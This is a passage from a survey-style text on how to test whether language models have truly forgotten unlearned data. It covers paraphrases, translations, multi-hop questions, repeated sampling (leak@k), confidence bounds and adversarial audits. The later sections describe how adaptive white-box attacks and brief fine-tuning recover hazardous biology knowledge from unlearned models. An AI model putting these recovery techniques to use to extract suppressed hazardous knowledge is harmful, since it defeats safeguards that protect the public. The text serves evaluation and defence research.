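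It is also unclear whether the remaining gap in Hindi comes from remembered facts. The test detects any difference from the retrained model, including damage, and the unlearned model's general score in Hindi had fallen from 0.41 to 0.28. Poor translation is a less likely explanation, because the model passed on the Hindi translations in Roman letters, even though bilingual reviewers accepted slightly fewer of those they sampled (94.25%, compared with 96.5% for the other Hindi translations).

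The opposite direction gives stronger evidence. After unlearning in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi but had p-values of 0.00165 in English and 0.0000009 in Italian. The Italian gap was still about 0.19, down from 0.31. Testing this model only in Hindi would have missed a large difference. Lizzo and Heck suggest that models store facts partly in a form shared between languages and partly in language-specific forms. When they removed the shared part, the model forgot in every language, whereas removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language. These results all come from one unlearning method and from invented facts.

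From this they derive three levels of testing:

1. **In-distribution forgetting** uses the benchmark's own questions, as TOFU does.
2. **Access-path generalisation** asks for the same information by other routes, such as paraphrases, translations or other scripts.
3. **Adversarial recoverability** covers deliberate attempts to get the information back, including purpose-built prompts and relearning.

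JensUn's evaluation mostly belongs to the second level, but it covers only English. Lizzo and Heck recommend that benchmarks report which routes a claim of forgetting has been tested against. Readers could then see that a score of 0% does not measure forgetting in Hindi.

### Questions that need more than one step

Someone who rewords a question is still asking for the forgotten fact itself, but they can also ask for something that follows from it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer answers questions about Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. To get the continent right without guessing, the model has to use the nationality.

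They built such questions from pairs of facts and left out the fact that connects them. For example, they asked on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. Earlier benchmarks mostly used chains of this kind. *GONE* (2026) also has two-step and three-step questions, but their final answer is the forgotten item. Qian and colleagues added five other logical structures, including elimination (ruling out every option but one) and modus tollens (concluding that a claim is false because one of its consequences is false).

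The measure of forgetting compares accuracy after unlearning with accuracy before it. A score of 100 means the model lost all its correct answers, and 0 means it lost none. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
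| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |

The task-vector method subtracts from the model's parameters the change that training on the unwanted data would produce, and PALU acts mainly on the first words of an answer. With the task vector, the model lost about 60% of its accuracy on direct questions and chains but less than 28% on modus tollens questions, so a developer who tested only the first two types would overestimate the forgetting. No structure is hardest for every method, so a developer cannot rely on testing one difficult type.

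A correct answer to such a question is good evidence of leakage if it is hard to guess, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence of forgetting. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that models often failed to combine two facts in one step even when they answered 97% of questions about the separate facts correctly. Qian and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing models that did well on their questions before unlearning, but unlearning can also damage reasoning. In one of their experiments, PALU roughly halved the score on a general reasoning test, and a model damaged this way may fail a two-step question while still retaining both facts.

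Their measure also does not subtract what a retrained model could infer or guess. This matters more here than for paraphrases, because the name of a person's home town alone may suggest a continent.

### What a list of questions can establish

JensUn's evaluation takes a maximum over a fixed list of prompts. If $Q$ is that list and $\mathcal{A}$ is the full class of queries that an attacker could use, then

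$$\max_{q\in Q} s(M,q)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(M,a)$$

The measured score is a lower bound on the true worst case. One correct answer can prove a leak, but even if every tested query fails, an untested one might succeed. The bound also applies to total leakage, not the excess over a model retrained without the facts. Singh and colleagues had no such model to compare with, because Llama learned the facts somewhere in its original training data, so they relied on questions that are hard to guess.

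The list doesn't cover attackers who revise a prompt after seeing the response, or who send the same wording many times, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do. A developer can also pass the test without changing the model. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each question and response for a forgotten author's name and, if it finds one, replaces the response with an apology. It blocked at least 99.7% of TOFU's forget-set questions on every split. It would also block any paraphrase that kept the name.

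Writing a longer list helps, but the list has no natural end. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Erasure Illusion* that full coverage would require questions on everything that can be inferred from the forget set, which is as hard as unlearning itself. They instead generate test material automatically by training a model briefly on the forget set, collecting text that this training made more probable, and altering it until it no longer closely resembles the original. Scores on the new text differed substantially from scores on the forget set in 61.1% of their combinations of models, datasets and measures, and mostly suggested that unlearning had been less successful.

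This counts against the unlearned models only if the request covers more than the listed text. Someone who wants a novel's exact text removed may not care that the model can still write convincing fan fiction, which is the kind of related text Jia and colleagues have in mind. If the request is to remove dangerous knowledge, reworded questions about the original documents would cover too little.

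## Leak@k: counting the worst of many sampled answers

JensUn's evaluation sends each wording of a question to the model once. Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed leak@k to measure what an attacker gets by repeating the same question. An experimenter samples k answers to one question, scores each for leakage and keeps the highest score.

### Why greedy decoding misses answers

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random. Two settings control the draw. The temperature $T$ changes how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, by replacing each probability $P(v)$ with one proportional to

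$$P(v)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as $T$ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Suppose three tokens can come next, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the forgotten fact begins with the second. Greedy decoding never produces it. Sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 1 produces it 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 cuts this to about 3%, but someone who asks a hundred times will probably still see it. A top-p of 0.2 rules it out, because the first token's probability already exceeds 20%.

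This probably explains why top-p mattered more than temperature in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments on TOFU. Leakage hardly grew with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it did grow when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) traced the effect through a single passage that Pythia 12B had memorised. They supplied 50 tokens and checked whether the model would continue with the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so it chose another and diverged from the passage. With the correct 37th token in place, every later token would have ranked first. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, or about once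 in six tries.

Reisizadeh and colleagues describe something similar in an unlearned model. The forgotten fact was the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. In the samples that leaked it, the model gave "4" an average probability of 18% after the pound sign, but gave "5" an average of 64% after "£4". They conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses the start of an answer, and that the model becomes confident again once a sample gets past it. The example is weak evidence because the averages come from only two leaking samples, and the 86% probability of a final "0" after "£45.5" would be expected for almost any price.

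Greedy decoding can also exaggerate what an ordinary user sees. In one of their TOFU tests, 19% of the 400 forget-set questions leaked under greedy decoding. When they sampled instead, these questions leaked only 62.4% of the time, while the questions that had looked safe began to leak 10.7% of the time. The two changes nearly cancelled, so the average moved only from 19% to 20.5%. An evaluator who looked at the average alone would miss that many of the "safe" questions were not safe. (The model is not named at that point, but the numbers match NPO.)

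The number of samples needed for this to matter varies. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that random decoding needed between 3 and 81 samples per text to extract more training sequences than greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues found that a smaller Pythia model had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3% on Enron emails and a maximum rate of 9.04% under repeated sampling. But when they counted a text as extractable only if it was almost certain to appear, the sampled rate took about 169 queries to match the greedy rate. Which rate is more relevant depends on how many times someone will query the model.

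### From the average to the maximum

Let $S_1,\dots,S_k$ be the leakage scores of $k$ independent answers to the same question. Then

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

At $k=1$ this is the ordinary average leakage of the question. Increasing $k$ gives more weight to rare, revealing answers. If the score is yes or no and each answer leaks with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, as for independent rewordings, so a model that leaks 1% of the time has a leak@128 of

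$$1-0.99^{128}\approx 0.72$$

Increasing $k$ moves leak@k towards the worst case, but the limit is uninformative because it is the same for every model. With top-p at 1 and a temperature above 0, a model gives every possible string some probability, so leak@k approaches 1 as $k$ grows without limit, even for a retrained model. The measure is informative only at a stated $k$, which serves as the attack budget. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a company could enforce this budget by limiting how many queries a user may send.

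Taking the maximum also assumes that the attacker can recognise the right answer. This is reasonable for a credit card number, which a thief can test, and Hayes and colleagues use this reasoning to justify counting a single success in many tries. It is less reasonable for the occupation of an obscure person's father. An attacker who receives 128 answers naming 40 occupations has learned little if they cannot tell which one is true, yet leak@128 counts the fact as fully leaked. For facts that nobody can check, the share of samples that give the true answer would better measure what the attacker has learned.

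Reisizadeh and colleagues estimate leak@k from $n$ samples, where $n$ is larger than $k$. If $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, their estimate for a yes-or-no score is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ contain no leak. The estimate is unbiased because $k$ answers picked at random from $n$ independent ones are also independent, so the fraction equals $(1-p)^k$ on average. For graded scores, the estimate is the highest score in a group of $k$ answers, averaged over every possible group. Drawing exactly $k$ answers and recording their highest score is also unbiased, but the result varies more from run to run.

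The estimate for a single question can still be far off. Reisizadeh and colleagues sample $n=200$ answers per question. At $k=128$, the estimate is 0 if none of the 200 answers leaks, 0.64 if one does and 0.87 if two do. A question with a true leak rate of 1% has a true leak@128 of 0.72, but about 13% of the time none of its 200 answers leaks and the estimate is 0. These errors largely average out over 400 questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one full evaluation 25 times with different random seeds, the standard deviation at $k=128$ was only 0.0066.

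Like JensUn's score, the benchmark result is still an average over questions, so leak@k is a worst case only over samples.

### Results on TOFU

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on all of TOFU's invented authors, then unlearned 10% of them. The scores below are for answers sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1. They scored answers with an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. An answer scores 1 if it implies the true answer and 0 otherwise. RULE-GradDiff combines GradDiff with their own method, RULE. The last column is calculated by subtracting the retrained model's score from the column before it.

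| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Difference from retrained at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

Ordinary GradDiff falls between NPO and no unlearning. Its score rises from 0.261 for one sample to 0.474 for four, 0.658 for 16 and 0.830 for 128. (The appendix labels these numbers RULE-GradDiff, but that must be a mistake, because they match ordinary GradDiff's average elsewhere and are nowhere near RULE-GradDiff's scores.)

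The scores are lower than they would be if every question leaked equally often. If NPO's model leaked 20.6% of the time on each question, it would leak on practically all of them within 128 tries. Its score was only 0.745, so about a quarter of the questions must leak very rarely or not at all. The 20.6% average combines these questions with ones that leak more often, so it is a poor estimate of the leak rate for either group.

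Repeated sampling had less effect on other benchmarks. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, GradDiff stayed at 0.00 for all 128 samples, and NPO reached only 0.03. On WMDP's biology questions, NPO's accuracy was 26% regardless of the number of samples. That is close to chance on a four-option test, so the stable score may not show robust unlearning. When "Sorry, I don't know the answer" was added as an option, the model chose it 94.2% of the time. In free text, it often produced gibberish.

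### The model that never saw the facts

The retrained model was trained without data about the forgotten authors, yet by this test it leaks on 62% of questions within 128 tries. It would fail if a regulator required that no sampled answer contain a forgotten fact, even though it is the model that unlearning is supposed to imitate.

Some of the 62% must come from lucky guesses. TOFU asks about genres, parents' occupations and whether an author's books have become films, and many of these questions have only a few plausible answers. Ten blind guesses among four options will include the right one 94% of the time. An exact run of 50 tokens is practically impossible to guess, so repeated sampling gives a much clearer result for copied text than for short facts. Hayes and colleagues tested for luck by asking a Pythia model to complete 10,000 spam emails that it had not seen in training. Even when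 an email needed only a 10% chance of appearing to be counted, almost none qualified until the number of queries passed 50,000.

The model can also infer answers from the question and from the authors it kept. GPT-4 wrote all 200 authors from the same kind of prompt, so a model can learn a good deal about the other 20 from the 180 it kept. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for a similar result. The paper's retrained model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, leaked on 23.75% of direct questions with only one answer per question, compared with 98.25% for the model without unlearning.

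They used GPT-4o as the judge and told it to ignore anything a model could reasonably guess from the question. This makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to lenient scoring, but their examples suggest that the judge did not follow the instructions consistently. One "leak" was the statement that no book by the invented author Adib Jarrah had become a film or series, which is the obvious guess for most authors. Another was that Aysha Al-Hashim, who writes in a genre called Love Inspired, had occasionally tried historical fiction. The question had asked whether she ever wrote in other genres, and historical fiction is a natural guess.

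Reisizadeh and colleagues' entailment model also has problems. In one of their examples, the true answer is that Ji-Yeon Park writes about leadership, with a focus on personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness. The model accepted a response that left out organisational effectiveness but mentioned the rest. A reader would probably call this a leak too, but the response does not strictly imply the full answer.

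The scorer can also be too strict. Even without unlearning, the model's greedy answers passed on only 34.3% of questions, although it had trained on all of them. Either this small model learned the facts poorly or the scorer rejected many correct answers. Wrong acceptances distort leak@k more than wrong rejections do, as with JensUn's judge. If the scorer wrongly accepted 0.76% of answers, independently and at the same rate on every question, those errors alone would give a leak@128 of 0.62.

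Errors that rare cannot explain the retrained model's average of 16.9% for one sample, though. Errors common enough to explain it would push leak@128 close to 1 if they were spread evenly across questions, so the accepted answers must be concentrated in some of the questions. Guessing would produce this pattern, since some questions are much easier to guess than others, but so would a scorer that is lenient on particular questions.

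The retrained model's average leakage roughly doubled, from 8.3% under greedy decoding to 16.8% under sampling, which does not fit simple guessing. A guesser with well-calibrated probabilities should do at least as well by always giving the most likely answer as by sampling. Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most likely complete answer, so this comparison is only approximate. Still, the gap suggests that the retrained model assigns high probability to wrong answers about some authors, or that the scorer accepts some rambling samples that it should reject.

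All three explanations are probably partly true, with guessing and inference accounting for most of the effect. Someone could settle the question with fairly little work by reading a few hundred of the retrained model's accepted answers and running the same test on a Llama model that had never seen any TOFU author. If that model scored much lower than the retrained one, training on the retained authors must be helping the retrained model guess.

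News articles show the same effect. In examples from MUSE-News, the retrained model's most revealing answers included the correct figures for job cuts at Vodafone (11,000) and for the data hackers had stolen from a Russian weapons-maker (100 gigabytes). The number 100 is easy to guess, but 11,000 is harder and may have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

### What the comparison changes

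NPO looks better once the retrained model's score is subtracted, though its forgetting is still incomplete. Unlearning lowered leak@128 from 0.886 to 0.745, which is a small change on a scale from 0 to 1. But the excess over the retrained model fell from 0.264 to 0.123, a drop of a little over half. At $k=1$, NPO removed about 69% of the excess.

Averages can hide leaks here, as they do in TOFU's own test, because differences on separate questions cancel out. The amount by which NPO's model leaks more on each question could average anywhere from 0.12 to 0.38. Finding the true value requires comparing both models on each question, which the published averages don't allow.

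RULE searches for leaks and then trains against them. On TOFU, it samples 20 answers to every forget-set question, adds those that pass the entailment model's check to the forget set, and runs the unlearning method again. It does this three times, and also adds correct answers to retain-set questions to preserve the knowledge that the model should keep. The process takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for ordinary unlearning.

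In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a TOFU model with "no information leakage for a large number of generation samples". That is slightly too strong for a leak@128 of 0.041, but the reduction is very large. It is also partly a result of the design, because RULE trains on the test questions and chooses its training examples with the same scorer as the test. The model therefore learns to avoid exactly what the test measures. A fair test would use reworded questions about the same facts and a different scorer. Their procedure for MUSE is better in this respect, because they wrote new training questions and checked by hand that none overlapped with the test.

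A score of 0.041 also makes the model easy to tell apart from the retrained one, which scores 0.622. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) treats closeness to the retrained model as the main sign of success on TOFU, and by that standard RULE-GradDiff is further from the target than the model with no unlearning. In practice, such a low score could reveal the forgotten answer. If someone asks whether Adib Jarrah's books have become films and none of 128 sampled answers is no, they can work out that the answer is no. This is harder when there are more possible answers, but a conspicuous gap in the samples would still be a clue.

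Someone who only wants a chatbot to stop naming their employer may not mind such a gap, but the low score is no evidence that the model matches one trained without the data. Kim and colleagues found that several standard methods scored well below their retrained model's 23.75%, including NPO at 8.5% and GradDiff at 0%. Much of the apparent forgetting on these questions was incoherent text. When they rated answers from 0 to 1 by their probability under the retrained model, the retrained model's own answers scored 0.86, NPO's 0.05 and GradDiff's 0.006.

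A developer can also lower leak@k by making the model less random. Scholten and colleagues add a penalty during unlearning that makes the model's answers to forget-set questions more predictable, and a small term with the opposite effect on the retain set so that other answers stay varied. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds 0.9. If a model always gives the same answer, leak@128 equals leak@1, but that answer may itself be a leak. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests, NPO with this penalty leaked on 25.2% of questions under greedy decoding, compared with 19.0% for NPO alone.

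### What 1,024 clean samples show

A leak@k of 0 means that none of the sampled answers leaked, but the true rate may be higher. Scholten and colleagues had already addressed this in 2024 with a guarantee that holds for any output distribution. They sample $n$ answers to a question, count the leaks and calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from counts of successes and failures.

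With no leaks, the bound has a simple form. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to the accepted risk of error $\alpha$ gives the largest rate that the result has not ruled out. Scholten and colleagues used $n=1024$ and $\alpha=0.01$, so

$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}=1-0.01^{1/1024}\approx 0.0045$$

An evaluator can therefore say with 99% confidence that the model leaks at most 0.45% of the time. This sounds reassuring until someone asks 1,000 times. The chance of at least one leak could then be as high as

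$$1-(1-p_{\max})^{1000}=1-0.01^{1000/1024}\approx 0.989$$

This is an upper limit, and the true chance may be zero. But the samples don't rule out a leak rate at which an attacker making 1,000 queries would almost certainly succeed. A larger sample doesn't lower this limit if the number of attempts grows in proportion. When the number of attempts equals the number of clean samples, the limit is $1-\alpha$, or 99% here, at any sample size.

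To show with 99% confidence that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, an evaluator would need about 90,000 clean samples for each question. For TOFU's 400 questions, that is about 36 million answers. At the speed that Reisizadeh and colleagues report for their small model, generating and scoring them would take about 12 days, which is feasible but too slow for routine use. The confidence level also applies to each question separately. For all 400 bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, the evaluator can divide $\alpha$ by 400. With 1,024 clean samples, this raises the bound from 0.45% to about 1.0%.

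Graded scores cost more. If leakage is a word-overlap score, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer exceeds a chosen threshold by adding a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

to the share of samples above it. With 1,024 samples this margin is 4.7%, about ten times the yes-or-no bound. In return, the guarantee holds for every threshold at once, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one in advance.

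The bound is more useful when a model does leak. Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten it, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. If none of the 1,024 sampled answers to a question had leaked, the bound would have been 0.45%. It takes roughly 80 leaks to push the bound past 10%, so the high bounds reflect many correct answers and not just statistical caution. However, the researchers counted an answer as a leak if it contained a keyword, and they had no retrained model to show how often such keywords appear by chance.

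Reisizadeh and colleagues criticise this earlier work for measuring average leakage and ignoring the effect of repeated sampling. The criticism is fair for the summary score that Scholten and colleagues recommend during development, which adds twice the standard deviation to the mean, but less fair for the yes-or-no bound, since the formula $1-(1-p)^k$ turns a bound on $p$ into a bound on leak@k. The two approaches work well together because leak@k estimates how much a given number of samples extracts, while the bound limits how much leakage those samples may have missed.

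Sampling is unnecessary for an exact string. Hayes and colleagues calculate the probability of a passage with one query by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. They checked this on 250 texts, and the results agreed with what they saw in 1,000 samples of each. The method works well for a phone number or a paragraph from a novel, but a fact such as someone's occupation can appear in an enormous number of sentences, and the calculation covers only one at a time.

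Any guarantee based on sampling also depends on the sampling settings. Scholten and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, so a forgotten answer whose first token always fell in the least likely 10% could never be sampled. Their bound doesn't apply if an attacker can set top-p to 1, because that changes the distribution, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover other prompts. Sampling also measures only what the model writes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports that decoders trained on the internal states of unlearned models recovered forgotten text word for word, even though almost none of it appeared in the models' answers. An attacker with a copy of the model could try this without sampling any answers.

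## The 2024 adversarial audit and its model in adversarial-example research

Leak@k and the sampling bounds cover an attacker who can only query the model. Someone who has a copy of the model can also read its internal states, alter its parameters or train it further. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearned models against an attacker with this access. Its approach came from work on image classifiers, where researchers had spent about ten years proposing defences and breaking them.

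### Small changes to pictures

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of several classes. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing the pixels of a correctly labeled picture, so slightly that a person sees no difference, can make a classifier label it incorrectly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it as a picture that is close to the original by some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong.

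This definition needs a rule for "close". A common one lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Let $S$ be the set of changes that the rule allows, and let $f$ be the classifier. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures that $f$ labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

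Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its true label, and the term in braces is 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A single change that causes a wrong label brings the minimum to 0. Like JensUn's score, robust accuracy therefore takes the worst case over changes and the average over pictures.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the ordinary and robust accuracy of 186 defended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. So the model classifies about 18 in every 100 pictures correctly until someone alters their pixels. The best undefended classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures, so robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points.

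Nobody has an efficient way to calculate the minimum exactly for a large network, so evaluators run an attack, which is a search for a damaging change. Like a list of paraphrases, the search can miss failures, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

### How the defences fell

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. Some defences made the gradient useless, so the usual attacks failed even though small changes to the image could still cause errors.

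Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference, ICLR, had accepted in 2018. Each paper claimed that its defence could withstand a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits that each paper had set for attackers.

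One of the seven defences resized and padded every picture at random. Its developers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack that reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defence changed how the classifier encoded pixel values and combined this with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial examples. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A better attack reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone, so the new encoding had weakened the classifier even though it improved the reported score.

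The conclusion was that a defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs knowing how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes a defence, whereas its developers have to show that no attack can work. They also advise against artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second.

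They advise evaluators who run several attacks to take the worst result for each picture and then average. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on half of the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Either attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture leaves 0%.

Two of the nine defences held up. The stronger was a version of adversarial training from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their training procedure searches for the most damaging change to each picture, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error $L$ on the altered picture:

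$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

They had claimed only 46% on CIFAR-10 because they had already tested their model with a strong attack. Athalye and colleagues could not bring the result below that figure.

### A dissent about the rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers face the restrictions assumed in well over fifty papers, where the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video to avoid detection, since the viewers won't mind, and spammers can make their images from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need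 to make an undetectable change and did not find a convincing example.

They also describe an attacker who submits unmodified pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on such pictures. According to Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one unmodified picture in 16, compared with one in 200 for the best undefended model.

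Good results under one set of rules may not carry over to another. Mądry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits had withstood every attack under its original rules. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed changes to the background that left the digits perfectly legible, its accuracy fell to 0%.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, gives a different view within it. Goodfellow argues that in security the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A developer should therefore weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to be present. In one example in the paper, a defended model is worth using only if attackers are there at least 7.1% of the time. Applied to forgetting, with $\pi$ as the share of queries that come from attackers, this would give a score of

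$$(1-\pi)\,L_{\text{avg}}+\pi\,L_{\max}$$

This compromise is sensible for errors that each cause harm separately, such as misread road signs. It is less suitable for secrets, because an attacker who extracts a phone number once can publish it, and the harm then no longer depends on how many attackers there were.

An unrealistic attack can still be useful for testing what a model has learned. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list defence against real attackers as only one reason to study robustness. They also treat robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning, separate from ordinary performance, because small changes to the input can make a classifier that normally outperforms people do no better than random guessing. An evaluator should make clear which purpose a test has, because a test of security must use realistic attackers.

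### What changed with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 recent language-model defences. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

Failed attacks are also harder to interpret for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, for instance by substituting a different image. Evaluators therefore checked attacks by removing the limits, and an attack that still failed had to be faulty. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain that this check does not work for language models. Automated attacks often fail even on undefended models, and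 people still find better attacks by hand, so a low success rate may reflect a weak attack.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, reach a similar conclusion about six research areas, including unlearning. They accept that newer models may resist ordinary misuse better, but think worst-case security has barely improved. Both groups recommend narrower problems with precise definitions. This recommendation is in tension with the argument of Gilmer and colleagues, who had criticised a precisely defined problem for having little to do with real attackers. Rando and colleagues discuss the possibility that work on language models looks less successful because researchers are finally studying realistic threats. They recommend that papers state whether they are studying a real threat or a simplified scientific problem, which would address at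 least part of Gilmer and colleagues' complaint.

### At least one way

Łucki and colleagues brought the adversarial approach to unlearning for safety. They consider unlearning unsuccessful if there is "at least one way of recovering significant accuracy" on the hazardous subject without changing the model's parameters, or by changing them only through training on data that has little or nothing to do with that subject. The restriction on training data is meant to stop an attacker from teaching the model the material again and calling it recovery, but whether it excludes every attack that supplies the answers is disputed.

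They tested an open model, Zephyr-7B, on WMDP's 1,273 four-option biology questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. They took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have refused to answer in conversation, so that a refusal would not be counted as forgetting.

They tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, and a model with ordinary safety training on the same subjects. The safety training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, in this case a refusal to the hazardous answer. Before any of these treatments, Zephyr answered 64.4% of the questions correctly. The table gives accuracy after treatment, then after the strongest recovery of each permitted kind for which they state a figure.

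| Treatment | Before recovery | Parameters unchanged | Brief training on retain-set data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| DPO (safety training) | 27.9% | 50.7% | 57.0% |

RMU's model recovered everything it appeared to have lost. The difference between 64.7% and 64.4% is well within the margin of error for a test of this length. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, the original could answer about 53% of the questions, RMU's model appeared able to answer about 7%, and after the brief training it could answer about 49%. When Łucki and colleagues used more retain-set data, all three models recovered fully.

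The audit's summary table gives 62.4% for RMU after further training, but that result used a few examples from the forget set, so it does not meet the audit's criterion. The 61.6% result comes much closer. Calling its training data "unrelated" is still a little generous, because the retain set covers general biology and the audit had no retrained model with which to measure how much that material alone would add. However, a small amount of it is very unlikely to contain answers to hundreds of specialised questions.

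### Was unlearning any better than safety training?

Developers proposed unlearning for hazardous knowledge because safety training was easy to bypass. A model that has lost the knowledge should be safer than one that has only learned to refuse. In the table, RMU was easier to reverse than safety training, and NPO was somewhat harder to reverse.

NPO's advantage may partly reflect damage to the model. The NPO model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, whereas RMU's fell only to 57.1%. After the brief training, the NPO model still scored about 12 points below the original on hazardous biology, and general weakness would explain some of that gap. But the safety-trained model had an even lower MMLU score, 49.7%, and still recovered more, so damage is probably not the whole explanation. Łucki and colleagues take NPO's results as a sign of deeper unlearning,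 which seems reasonable if that isn't taken to mean full removal.

RMU did better than the other methods when Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers from the models' intermediate layers. Accuracy was 31.8% for RMU, 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for the safety-trained model. An evaluator who had run only this test could have concluded that RMU erased the knowledge. But an attack that earlier researchers had found ineffective against RMU reached 53.9% once the researchers adapted it to the method. Similarly, the defences from 2018 had resisted generic attacks but failed against attacks designed for them.

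Whether the audit was fair depends on what RMU's developers had promised. They had assumed a black-box attacker, who can send prompts but cannot see inside the model, so a white-box attack does not refute their security claim. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that white-box attacks matter for open models, which anyone can download. They also assume that the attacker has the original model or can construct an equivalent, but a real attacker with the original would have no reason to attack the unlearned version. The audit, particularly its most successful recovery, is therefore better evidence of what remains in the parameters than of how much an attacker would gain, although the researchers also developed a version of the attack that does not need the original.

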